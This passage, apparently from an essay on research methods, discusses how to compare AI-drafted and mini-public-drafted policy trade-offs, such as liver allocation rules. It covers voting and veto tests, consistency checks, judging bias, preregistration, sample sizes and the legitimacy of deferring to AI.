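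Percentages are the same in either unit, but they change with the scale's starting point. B's score is never more than about 3% worse than the best, compared with 11% for D and 12% for A. If the authority counted only deaths above 400 a year, A and B would each be as much as 60% worse than the best.

Regret is more useful when people can narrow the range of weights. If w lies between 2 and 5, the largest regrets measured in deaths are 20 for A, 4 for B and 30 for D. Measured in points, they are 4, 2 and 15. B is best in both units, so the objection no longer matters. I would trust a regret calculation only when the same option is best in both units.

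Changing the weights can alter real recommendations just as much. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to search for combinations of policies against harms from generative AI. For political manipulation, 31 possible measures gave just over two billion combinations. Each combination's score was a weighted sum of harm reduction, cost and public support. With equal weights, the algorithm selected only a few cheap and popular measures, but when harm reduction had more weight, it selected a long and varied list.

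Barnett and colleagues sensibly offer the combinations as a starting point for deliberation. "Equal" weights are not neutral when one component comes from severity ratings and another from the researchers' own cost ratings.

### Counting people instead of units

Another approach is to ask people which proposals they accept. Suppose 55 of 100 residents think w is 1 and rank the rules A, B, C, D, while the other 45 think w is 8 and rank them D, B, C, A. Each resident approves their top two rules.

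- On approval, B wins with 100 residents, ahead of A with 55 and D with 45.
- In pairwise votes, A beats every other rule by 55 to 45.
- On acceptance by the least satisfied group, B scores 100%. Every other rule scores zero, because at least one group rejects it entirely.

None of these measures needs an agreed w, but each relies on an assumption about people. Pairwise votes don't record how strongly anyone feels. Approval depends on how much people will put up with. To find the least satisfied group, someone first has to define the groups.

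Vague statements can also win high approval. *Agora* (2026), which describes an AI tool for teaching people to find consensus, therefore rates a statement's quality separately from its support. Its scoring guide gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may be popular but low in quality. For liver allocation, the simplest safeguard is to vote only on complete rules.

Some researchers have a language model estimate acceptance instead of asking people. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to rank statements on each participant's behalf and reports the worst rank a statement receives. This is a good way to find a statement that somebody would hate, but because the participants didn't do the ranking themselves, it can't show that anyone would accept the result.

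### A veto for minorities

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose a stricter test of common ground, based on the *proportional veto core*. A group can block an option if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives:

share of alternatives they all prefer > 1 − the group's share of the population

The 45 residents who put A last can block it if they all prefer more than 55% of the rules to it. They can, because they prefer the other three of the four rules, or 75%. The other 55 residents can block D because their threshold is only 45% and they also prefer 75% of the rules to it. All the residents together can block C because they all prefer B. No group can block B, so it is the only rule in the core.

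The test also gives each option a graded score, which is the smallest amount ε we would have to add to the right-hand side to avoid rejecting the option. The score is 0 for B, 0.20 for A, 0.25 for C and 0.30 for D.

Chooi and colleagues criticise the Habermas Machine for choosing statements with the Schulze method, which lets a slight majority override everyone else. They imagine a model that writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins regardless of the number of neutral ones. The veto test would let the minority block it. In experiments with preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes selected statements with a large ε. Language models that wrote common-ground statements directly performed well, but significantly worse when the researchers hadn't tuned them to the population.

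A weakness of the veto test is that its result depends on the mix of alternatives. Suppose a model drafts A 60% of the time and the other three rules 40% of the time. The 45 residents now prefer only 40% of the drafts to A, so they can no longer block it. The other 55 prefer 60% of the drafts to B, which is enough to block B. The result has reversed, although no resident's preferences have changed. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable, but this is hard to achieve if one side built the model.

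### Representing disagreement in a set of statements

When a group is divided, a set of statements may describe its views better than any single one. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a way to write and test such a set. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of voting, and their approach is "generative" because a language model writes new options instead of choosing from a fixed list.

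Their standard is *balanced justified representation*. For 100 people and five statements, it works like this:

1. Match 20 people to each statement.
2. Look for a group of at least 20 people and another statement that they would all rate at or above some level.
3. If every member's own statement falls below that level, the set fails, because the group is large enough to deserve a statement and didn't get a good one.

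Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and used GPT-4o to write five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched each person to one of them to maximize the average rating. 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But 78 said the same about a set that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt, so the new method raised the count by only six.

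The researchers also looked for groups that one set had neglected and that a statement from the other set would have served better. The largest such group had five people for the new method's set and nine for the simple method's, so neither reached the 20 needed for a failure. This check is incomplete because it compared each set with only five alternatives. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest also letting participants vote on each other's statements, and adopting the AI's set only if no participant's statement reveals a failure. A panel's report could be tested the same way.

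In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total length of the statements instead of their number. Their system gives each view space in proportion to its support, because giving equal space to a view held by nine people and the opposite view held by one would be misleading. They tested it on comments from 41 participants in an online deliberation about Bowling Green, Kentucky. Of the alternative statements they checked, 5% revealed a failure by their system, compared with 13% to 37% for four simpler methods.

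However, the ratings of these statements came from GPT-4o, not from participants. Boehmer and colleagues found a relatively low correlation between two ways of asking GPT-4o what the same people would think, so the failure rates may reflect how GPT-4o answers more than what people in Bowling Green think.

Representation is also the wrong measure for a final decision. A set containing both A and D would include each group of residents' favourite rule, but the transplant authority would still have to choose one. Representation is better suited to checking, before anyone decides, whether an AI or a panel has described the disagreement fairly.

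### Adding or multiplying people's gains

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested two formulas against people's judgments of what makes a good compromise. The utilitarian formula adds up each group's benefit. The contractualist formula, called the Nash product, multiplies them, which favours proposals that everybody has a reason to agree to.

In one scenario, two proposals would save three groups of equal size money on medical visits. The first saves them $1, $101 and $101, and the second saves each group $51. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has a far higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

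Participants chose the "best compromise" from three proposals in scenarios where the formulas disagreed. With numbers alone, 116 of 216 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, 145 to 165 matched the product and 24 to 38 matched the sum, even though the researchers designed one chart to make the sum easy to see. People also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality and to a rule that considers only the worst-off group.

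GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly. But in the main scenarios where both formulas selected the same proposal, it chose that proposal more often than chance in only one of four conditions, whereas people did so in all four. Something other than the two formulas was influencing GPT-4's choices, so its agreement with people in the first set could be misleading. Newer models might behave differently.

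This is good evidence that many people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing. But the participants were all American adults who answered alone, and discussion might have changed their minds. Each scenario also used a single kind of benefit, such as dollars or days of waiting, so the study is about conflicts between people rather than between objectives that have no common scale.

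The product can also be applied to the objectives without a common unit, because changing a unit multiplies every option's product by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking can depend on the starting point. Suppose the current liver policy results in 500 deaths and a gap of 25 points. B improves on it by 80 deaths and 13 points, for a product of 1,040, ahead of D with 800 and A with 500. If the current policy instead resulted in 600 deaths and a gap of 21 points, D would win with 2,240, against 1,620 for B and 200 for A. The product also assumes that a 1% larger gain is equally valuable on either objective, which is itself a judgment about the trade-off.

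### Tests that need no right answer

We can also check whether a judge is consistent without knowing which rule is best, for example by changing the wording or order of the options while keeping the facts the same. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models' choices depended on how the options were presented. When Low and colleagues used AI judges to compare group statements, they presented each pair in both orders and counted only the verdicts that stayed the same. Researchers who do this should also report how many verdicts they threw out, since a judge that usually contradicts itself isn't reliable on the rest.

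Support for an opt-out shifted in one of the juries on patient records, which suggests that panels can fail this test too. Panel members remember their earlier answers, so giving different wordings to different people is better than asking the same person twice.

Transitivity requires that someone who ranks A above B and B above D also ranks A above D. An adviser who instead ranked D above A could lead an authority to switch from D to B, from B to A and from A back to D, so that the authority paid for each change and ended up where it started. In financial decisions, a trader could exploit such a cycle to take money from whoever relied on the adviser, a scheme economists call a money pump.

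A panel's majority preferences can form a cycle even if no member's preferences do. Suppose three members rank the rules A–B–D, B–D–A and D–A–B, the third member because they dislike half-measures. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to D and D to A. This cycle comes from combining the members' votes, whereas a cycle in an AI's answers would be a reasoning problem, so researchers who compare the two should also test the members individually.

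The same applies to the small-improvement test. A panel might split evenly between A and D, and still split evenly when A improves to 399 deaths, either because members find the choice hard or because half are certain that A is better and half are certain that D is. Telling these apart requires each member's individual answer, with "neither is better" as an option. It is also worth asking members to choose between A and the improved A, because anyone who doesn't pick the improved version probably hasn't understood the question.

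Failing these tests is evidence against a judge, but passing them is weak evidence in its favour. A program that always minimised deaths would give the same answer under every wording and never produce a cycle, but it would accept a regional gap of any size to save one life.

### Scoring the reasons

Experts can judge the reasoning behind a decision instead of the decision itself. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas with 23,018 scoring criteria, written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical requirement. A response gains the absolute value of the weight if it meets a requirement or avoids a fault, and loses that amount otherwise. The total is then divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

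For the liver rules, a response might earn 3 points for stating how many more deaths result from each one-point gain in equality, 2 for considering rural patients and 3 for not recommending a dominated rule. If it overlooked rural patients but did the rest, it would lose 2 points instead of earning them and score (3 − 2 + 3) / 8, or 0.5. A response arguing for rule A and one arguing for rule D could both score 1.

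The researchers checked whether the criteria favoured particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality arguments of about 500 words for opposite decisions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is encouraging, though a test with so few cases could have missed a modest bias. A perfect score also seems unrealistic, since even these arguments averaged only a little over half.

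The models did worst at explaining how different considerations fit together, which includes trading them off. They satisfied between 27% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 65% (a large Qwen3 model) of the criteria for this, compared with 72% to 86% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. These are 2025 models, but their scores on maths, coding and general reasoning did not predict how well they did, so it would be unsafe to assume that newer models do better.

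Comparing an AI's score with a panel's would need care, because longer responses have more chances to satisfy a criterion. A panel's short report would score lower than a long AI answer. In several model families the smaller models scored higher, possibly because they wrote out more of their reasoning. *MoReBench* has a version that corrects for length, but the correction can't account for reasons that panel members discussed and left out of the report. The indices of deliberative quality measure how people argued, but not whether they covered what an expert thinks is relevant. Neither kind of score provides a basis for choosing between A and D.

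### Endorsement months later

People usually rate AI drafts in the same session in which they read them. Fluent text, a tiring discussion or the wish to agree could temporarily raise those ratings. Researchers could ask again after three or six months to see whether people still accept the proposal once these influences have faded and they have heard objections from friends, colleagues or the news.

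Suppose 80% of a panel's members endorse rule B on the day of their meeting and 75% still do six months later, while support for an AI's rule D among a similar group falls from 85% to 50% over the same period. The AI's rule has more support at first but less after six months. I would give more weight to the later ratings, because a transplant authority needs a rule that people will still support after the meeting.

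Lasting support still wouldn't prove that B was the better trade-off. People get used to rules they live under, and those who helped to choose one may defend it out of loyalty. If deaths rose by chance in the first months of rule B, participants might also regret a decision that was reasonable given what they knew. Some participants will drop out, and if the disappointed ones leave first, support will seem more durable than it is. Asking people why they changed their minds would help to show whether they were responding to a new argument or to a short run of bad results.

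## How should a fair comparison be designed?

Even a good measure produces misleading results if the AI had better information than the people, or if the judges wrote one of the proposals. Suppose a transplant authority wants to know whether an AI can propose liver allocation rules as well as mini-publics do. A fair test would follow these steps, and the researchers would publish the whole plan before collecting any data.

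| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the margin | Presenting an unclear result as a success |
| 2. Give both sides the same evidence, options and constraints | Mistaking better information for better judgment |
| 3. Pick a question whose outcome the model can't have read | Mistaking memory for judgment |
| 4. Run four separate arms | Crediting the AI with what stakeholders or discussion contributed |
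| 5. Edit the proposals to equal length and style | Rewarding persuasive wording |
| 6. Judge them with authorship hidden, then with it shown | Judging the author instead of the proposal |
| 7. Use several kinds of judge | Leaving the verdict to authors or to people with nothing at stake |
| 8. Recruit enough separate groups | Treating one panel's peculiarities as a general result |
| 9. Record "neither is better" as its own answer | Confusing a hard choice with a tie or a small sample |

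### Better, no worse or merely different

The authority could test whether the AI's rules are better than the mini-publics' rules, no worse by more than a set margin, or only different. If each judge compares one rule from each side and the margin is 5 percentage points, "no worse" means that at least 45% of judges prefer the AI's rule. The conclusion depends on the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data.

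| Interval for the share preferring the AI's rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 52% to 60% | Better |
| 46% to 54% | No worse, but not shown to be better |
| 41% to 53% | Inconclusive |
| 38% to 44% | Worse by more than the margin |

Researchers often wrongly report a finding of no significant difference as evidence that the two sides are equally good. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains this error for treatments such as psychotherapy and exercise, and the same logic applies here. A difference can fail to reach significance because the study had too few participants.

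The margin should reflect how much quality the authority would give up for the AI's speed and low cost. That is itself a trade-off without a common unit, so the authority should set the margin openly and in advance. Medical researchers often don't explain their margins. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of reporting in major medical journals, found that only 31% of 61 articles from a journal that publishes trial protocols justified the margin in the text. The figure rose to 64% when the reviewers also counted the protocols.

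Careless work makes a "no worse" result more likely because it hides real differences. For example, if the judges skim both rules and answer at random, about half will prefer each. One safeguard is to include a comparison with a known answer, such as rule B against rule C, which B dominates. If the judges don't clearly prefer B, their verdict can't support a claim that the AI is no worse. The mini-publics must also be good enough to serve as a standard, since matching a badly run panel would show little about the quality of the AI's proposals.

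Margins can also add up. Axelsson warns that if treatment C is within the margin of B, and B is within the margin of A, C may still be worse than A by more than the margin. An authority that tested each new AI system only against the previous one could end up with proposals far from what mini-publics would propose, so it should keep comparing its systems with human panels.

If a study claims only that the AI's rules differ from a human panel's, it doesn't need judges, but it needs several panels to show how much panels differ from each other.

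### The same evidence and the same limits

Both sides should get the same briefing, the same mortality forecasts and the same list of rules, and both should be free to propose others. If the mini-public questions surgeons and patients, the AI should receive the transcript. Both also need the same information about legal limits. During the US kidney reform, the federal government objected that one proposal discriminated by age. An AI not told about such a law could propose an attractive rule that the mini-public had rejected as illegal.

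The AI and the human deliberators don't need equal time, because speed is one of the AI's advantages. But the researchers have to control the number of attempts. If they generate 20 rules with the AI and submit the one they like best, they are adding their own judgment to the AI's. They should either submit the AI's first rule or let the AI choose among its own drafts by a method fixed in advance.

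The model may also have information about what people decided, as all six models did in the simulation of the South Korean reactor panel. Those models didn't use it well, but another model might repeat a published verdict and get credit for good judgment. The safest choice is a question that no panel has yet answered publicly. Otherwise, researchers can use a decision made after the model's training data end and switch off web search.

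Tessler and colleagues also tested the Habermas Machine on topics that weren't in its training data, as a precaution. This shows that the system hadn't just learned how to handle particular questions, but it doesn't rule out that the underlying language model had been trained on text about the same public debates.

### Four arms

The researchers should assign people at random to separate arms, so that differences in the results don't come from differences between the people.

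| Arm | How the proposal comes about |
|---|---|
| AI alone | The AI reads the briefing and proposes a rule |
| AI with input | The AI also reads what stakeholders want and why |
| Deliberation alone | A mini-public agrees on a rule without AI |
| Deliberation with an AI proposal | A mini-public receives an AI's rule and can adopt, change or reject it |

Any improvement from "AI alone" to "AI with input" comes from what the stakeholders said. Comparing "AI with input" with "deliberation alone" is the closest test of whether people gain anything by talking to each other instead of to a machine. Comparing the two deliberation arms shows whether an AI's proposal helps or misleads a panel. Tessler and colleagues (2026) also have this last use in mind when they describe an AI mediator's outputs as proposals that participants can criticise and reject.

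Members of the fourth arm should write down their own views before they see the AI's rule. Otherwise, the rule may become the starting point for everything they say. A panel might still do better with any draft to argue about, whoever wrote it, and a fifth arm that receives a draft written by a person would test for this.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Each participant read a neutral primer on one of three US policies. Before discussing that policy in groups of three, some watched an irrelevant video, some reflected on their own and some reflected with an AI's help. Without the participants who reflected on their own, the experiment could not have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of a few minutes' thought.

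Having everyone try every process is cheaper, and Anthis and colleagues did this with their three processes. But people who have already debated a topic bring their new opinions to the next process. Anthis and colleagues reduced this problem by randomising the order of the processes and drawing a topic at random each time. A mini-public that meets for several days can't easily do the same, so it is better to use a separate group for each process there.

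### Wording, names and attachment

An AI's draft may win because it reads well or because it is longer, as the Habermas Machine's statements were. An editor who doesn't know who wrote each proposal should put them all into the same format and length, so that the comparison tests the trade-offs and not the prose. Each edited version should give the rule, its forecast effects, the main reasons for it and the strongest objection. Each side should then confirm that the editing hasn't changed the meaning of its proposal. The editor should be human, because an AI might make every proposal sound like its own work.

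Some judges should see only the numbers, such as 420 deaths a year and a regional gap of 12 points. If a rule wins with its reasons attached but loses without them, the reasons made the difference. They may have drawn attention to something important or may just have been persuasive, so outsiders should check whether the reasons are true. If the authority wants to know who drafts better, it should skip the editing, because clear writing is then part of the test.

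Knowing who wrote an answer can also change how people judge it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned who had written them. The bias could also favour the AI. In the main Habermas Machine experiments, participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that the system's perceived objectivity affected how participants evaluated it, and that trust in it may come from misunderstanding its design.

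The remedy is to vary the real author and what the judges are told about the author independently. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) did this with scientific abstracts written by either a person or an AI, with the source shown or hidden. For the liver rules, a randomly chosen half of the judges would see the proposals with names, and the other half would see them without. Showing the same judges both versions is less reliable, because they may stick to their first answer to stay consistent.

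Suppose 57% of participants prefer the AI's rule when authorship is hidden and 50% when it is shown. The 57% figure is better evidence about the rule's content, but the 50% figure is a better guide to how the rule would be received, since a public authority can't keep the author secret. The published results should include both.

Judges may be able to tell whether an AI or a person wrote a rule even when the names are hidden. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI-written research proposals and 72% of the human-written ones. Judges should therefore guess who wrote each rule and say how sure they are, but only after giving their verdict. If only the judges who guessed correctly favor the AI's rules, hiding the names probably didn't conceal who wrote them. This check is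 imperfect, because a judge who thinks a rule is excellent may guess "AI" for that reason.

Editing and hiding can't remove people's attachment to a rule they recognise as their own. Members of a mini-public have spent days on their rule and may defend it for that reason alone. Researchers can measure this by having each panel rate another panel's rule as well as its own. If a panel gives its own rule 8 out of 10 and members of other panels give it 6, attachment could account for up to 2 points. Any remaining difference may come from reasons that only the first panel heard.

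### Who should judge?

Participants are the best source on the process because they know what was said and whether they had a fair hearing, but they are poor judges of their own result. Outsiders, such as transplant statisticians from another country, have no plan to defend and can spot false forecasts or a dominated rule, though they won't live with the consequences.

People who are affected but didn't take part have a stake in the outcome and no plan of their own to protect. In public decisions they are usually the largest group, and Tessler and colleagues point out that a deliberation may affect far more people than join it. For the liver rules, they would include patients on the waiting list in both cities and rural areas. They need the briefing and time to read it, or they will judge the plans with less information than the plans' authors had.

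A general sample of the public can't stand in for the people a trade-off affects. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the US and UK about AI that processes benefit claims faster but wrongly rejects more of them. Speed and accuracy have no common unit, and only claimants are directly harmed by a wrongful rejection.

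The first of the three experiments had 987 participants, representative of the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth claimed benefits. Participants rated 36 combinations of time saved (one to six weeks) and extra wrongful rejections (5% to 30%) on a scale from 0, "definitely a public servant", to 100, "definitely the AI program". On average, people answering for themselves accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants rated the AI 5.9 points lower than other people did.

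Half the participants answered from the other group's point of view. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8. The second experiment, with 1,462 people in the UK, had nearly equal numbers of each group and paid participants £0.03 for each prediction within 5 points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points, while the claimants' error of 0.9 points could have been due to chance. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits before, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon.

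These ratings mix a dislike of AI with a view about the trade-off. In the UK, people slightly preferred a public servant even when the AI was just as fast and accurate. The third experiment avoided this problem by having 800 Americans choose between two AI programs. For each percentage point of waiting time saved, claimants accepted about 0.2 points of lost accuracy and non-claimants about 0.3. Both groups gave accuracy similar weight, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

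The gaps are modest, and participants answered alone, so discussion between the two groups might have narrowed them. But the gaps still matter when choosing judges. Claimants made up a fifth of the sample, so a weighted average of the two rates would be about 0.28, close to what non-claimants want. An AI tuned to that figure could beat a claimants' panel in a vote of the general public and still be worse for most claimants. Researchers should report each group's verdict separately and state in advance which one decides the main claim.

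An AI shouldn't be the judge, even to save money. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared scores for 36 research proposals by people working with AI and 34 by people working with each other. GPT-4.1 gave an average score of at least 4 to 41.7% of the proposals made with AI and 23.5% of the others. A human panel gave scores that high to 16.7% and 17.6%, respectively. If only GPT-4.1 had judged, help from AI would have looked like a clear advantage.

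### How many groups?

The Habermas Machine won 56% of its comparisons with human mediators. To detect a preference of that size, researchers need enough judgments to tell 56% from 50%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*), the number is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.56 × 0.44)) / (0.56 − 0.50)]² ≈ 542

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. Showing that the AI is no worse requires more judgments. The same method gives about 780 if opinion is really split 50/50 and the margin is 5 points.

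Both figures assume that the judgments are independent. People who deliberate together hear the same witnesses and persuade each other, so a second member's answer adds less information than a stranger's would. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

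Here m is the number of people in a group, and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike members of the same group are. The ICC is typically between 0.01 and 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinics. At an ICC of 0.10, the design effect for groups of five is 1.4, so the study needs 759 people in 152 groups. For assemblies of 100, the design effect is 10.9, so the study needs about 5,900 people in 60 assemblies.

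| ICC | Groups of five | Assemblies of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 113 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 131 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 152 | 60 |

The correlation of 0.10 is an assumption, and several days of discussion could push it higher. A small pilot with several groups would give a rough estimate. Making the assemblies larger adds little information. At 0.10, one assembly of 100 gives about as much information as nine independent people, and one of 1,000 gives about as much as ten. A single citizens' assembly, however large or well run, therefore can't support a general claim that AI proposes better or worse trade-offs than people do.

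The proposals must vary too. If all 152 groups compared the same AI rule with the same human rule, the results would be precise for those two rules but would provide little evidence about other pairs. Tessler and colleagues had only 75 groups in their comparison with human mediators, but the groups judged new statements in every round, which provided more information than one vote per person.

### What to preregister

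In the published plan, researchers should fix the claim, the margin, the main group of judges and the number of groups. They should also name the model and version, give the exact prompt, and explain how they will choose among drafts and which participants they will exclude. Anthis and colleagues had 814 people finish their study and excluded the 68 who failed an attention check. If researchers make such a rule after seeing the results, they can use it to remove inconvenient answers.

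Preregistering a plan also makes failed predictions visible. Dong and colleagues preregistered three predictions for their UK experiment. They expected people to value a one-week gain in speed less than 5 percentage points of accuracy, but people valued the two about equally. The data gave little support to a second prediction, about distinct subgroups of opinion, and confirmed only the third, that non-claimants would misjudge claimants.

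Finally, the plan has to specify how to handle ties, when judges don't pick a side. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties typically made up 11.4% of votes between pairs of chatbots, but 21.1% when the two chatbots were closely matched. According to the study, discarding ties makes a difference look easier to detect than it is.

Suppose 1,000 judges compare two rules for allocating donor livers, one proposed by an AI and the other by a mini-public. The AI's rule gets 336 votes, the mini-public's gets 264, and 400 judges choose neither. The AI's share is 56% if the researchers drop those 400 judges, 53.6% if they split them equally between the two rules, and 33.6% if they count them all against the AI. Researchers who saw the votes first could pick the calculation that gave the result they wanted, so they should commit to one beforehand and publish all the counts.

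They should also find out what the 400 meant. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions the usual assumption that a draw between two chatbots means they are equally good. Judges of the liver rules should be able to answer "equally good", "neither is better, but they are not equal" or "I can't tell". Anyone who gives one of these answers would then see one rule again with a single death fewer. The combined answers point to different results:

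| Result | Pattern in the answers |
|---|---|
| Tie | Most judges say "equally good" and then choose whichever rule has improved |
| Hard choice | Many judges say "neither is better", and the small improvement doesn't change their answer |
| Divided opinion | Similar numbers firmly prefer each rule |
| Too little data | The confidence interval extends beyond the margin, so the study can't settle the claim |

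A judge who is merely unsure may give the same answers as one facing a hard choice. To tell them apart, the researchers can ask what further information would change the judge's mind, supply it if it exists, and repeat the question. If the judge still answers "neither", a hard choice becomes the more likely explanation, though some doubt about the judge's own values may remain.

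## Does it matter who proposed the trade-off?

Suppose a well-designed study finds that an AI's liver allocation rule is as good as the one a mini-public agreed on. The transplant authority might skip the mini-public to save money. Critics could accept the study's result and still object, because people who have to live with a rule may be entitled to a say in making it.

### Consent, accountability and participation

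The argument from consent starts with the people who lose. Compared with rule B, rule D results in more deaths and rule A leaves some regions further behind, and the law imposes these losses whether or not patients agree to them. The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that even a good decision must be one that the people it binds can endorse, so they are owed reasons they can accept. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, gives the example of a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. Even if she is certain he is wrong, she should take his concerns seriously, so that he can come to agree with the rule instead of merely obeying it.

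Lafont objects to any shortcut that requires *blind deference*, which is deferring to someone without any reason to expect them to decide as you would if you were informed. A patient defers blindly to an AI, however accurate its forecasts, if she has no idea how many deaths it would accept to narrow the regional gap. She wouldn't be deferring blindly to a doctor who shares her priorities, even if she knew nothing about transplants. Lafont thinks blind deference is still objectionable when people choose it freely, because citizens who authorised a dictator would not be living in a democracy, even if they could change their minds later.

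This argument also counts against mini-publics. Some of their defenders say the public should trust them because their members are ordinary people. Lafont replies that deferring to the majority of a random sample is just as blind, since for all a citizen knows, that majority could decide either way. Other defenders say mini-publics make better decisions, but she argues that a group of experts might then do better still. Anyone who defends mini-publics purely by their results therefore has no reason to prefer them, or the experts, to an AI that proposes better rules than either.

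Lafont's standard might even allow some deference to AI. She agrees with the political theorist Robert Goodin that people wouldn't be following the majority blindly if they had proof that doing so would get them their way most often. By the same reasoning, a patient who had seen an AI repeatedly reach the decisions she would have made after careful thought would have reason to trust it. A high average score across the whole population wouldn't give her that reason, because her values may be unusual.

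Accountability raises a different problem, because an official who adopts rule A can explain it, change it and lose their job over it, whereas an AI has no job to lose. But the members of a mini-public aren't accountable in this way either, since they are chosen by lottery and leave when their work is done. The argument therefore supports making an official responsible for the rule, whoever drafted it. The official might still blame the software, just as delegating the US organ rules has made it easier for legislators to avoid blame.

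Deliberation also changes the people who take part. America in One Room made participants less hostile to the other party, and participants in the US kidney reform influenced each other's ideas of fairness. An AI that wrote the same rule alone would provide neither benefit. But a mini-public provides these benefits only to the few people who take part. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in-person assemblies are often limited to 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Everyone else receives a finished recommendation, as they would from an AI.

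### Ratifying a proposal that someone else drafted

Legislators and voters often approve texts that they didn't write, so perhaps they could ratify an AI's proposal too. Lafont describes a dilemma in asking the public to ratify a mini-public's proposals. If people vote without having followed the discussion, they rely on uninformed opinions and the benefit of deliberating is lost. If they don't vote, they have to defer to the mini-public. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a blog post about choosing legislators by lottery, replies that an elected chamber could check the proposals and expose them to public scrutiny. It could do the same with an AI's proposals.

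But a yes-or-no vote gives people little control over the trade-off. Suppose voters can only accept or reject rule D, which is better than the current policy on both deaths and the regional gap. Everyone has a reason to accept it, including those who would prefer A or B. The vote could be unanimous even though the AI alone had chosen among the three rules. Voters need to see the alternatives and be able to amend the proposal.

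Defenders of AI proposals can also point out that experts already draft most policy. Lafont does not object to delegation if people have some reason to think the delegate shares their aims. A civil servant drafts rules for a minister whose aims voters can judge. An AI could do the same job if the minister knew how many extra deaths its draft would allow in exchange for a smaller gap.

Many of the people a trade-off affects are absent from any assembly. Children and future patients can't attend, and people with little time or money often don't. An AI could draw on interviews with thousands of people who would never have attended. But someone who attends can raise an objection that no interviewer thought to ask about, as Clive Grawe did at the Dallas meeting on the kidney rule.

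These replies are good reasons to let an AI draft a rule, but not to adopt the draft without giving the people it affects a chance to contest it.

### The penalty for AI in Germany

People may also care who runs the process, whatever philosophers conclude. Experiments on this question measure *perceived legitimacy*, which is whether people think they should accept a process or decision. Legitimacy itself depends on whether they have good reason to accept it.

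*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,850 people chosen to be representative of German adults. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, such as choosing topics, summarising contributions and checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to people. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality they expected, including whether they would trust the process.

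When AI performed the task, interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower (the average was 3.95) and expected quality was 0.29 points lower (the average was 4.16). These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. Respondents were especially hesitant about AI that summarises arguments or combines opinions, which is roughly what the Habermas Machine does. They rated AI fact-checkers about the same as human ones.

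The penalty was small or absent among people who saw large benefits and few risks in AI. An AI-run assembly could therefore be less representative, because sceptics would be more likely to decline the invitation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide".

The respondents only read about AI that helps people deliberate, and that AI didn't propose any trade-offs. Participants who used the Habermas Machine preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experience may make people more favourable. But people decide whether to attend before they gain that experience, so organisers can't ignore their initial reluctance.

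### Accepting a decision that goes against you

Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay and colleagues tested whether it increases when the losers can hear why others disagreed with them. They had 181 people in the United States vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants.

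About half the participants had first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and views. The researchers also gave about half the participants an interactive chart of the people who had been interviewed. Those with the chart had to explore the profiles of three people with different levels of support for the proposal, which included recordings of them describing their experiences. The other participants voted and then saw only the result. The result always went against the participant's stated preference.

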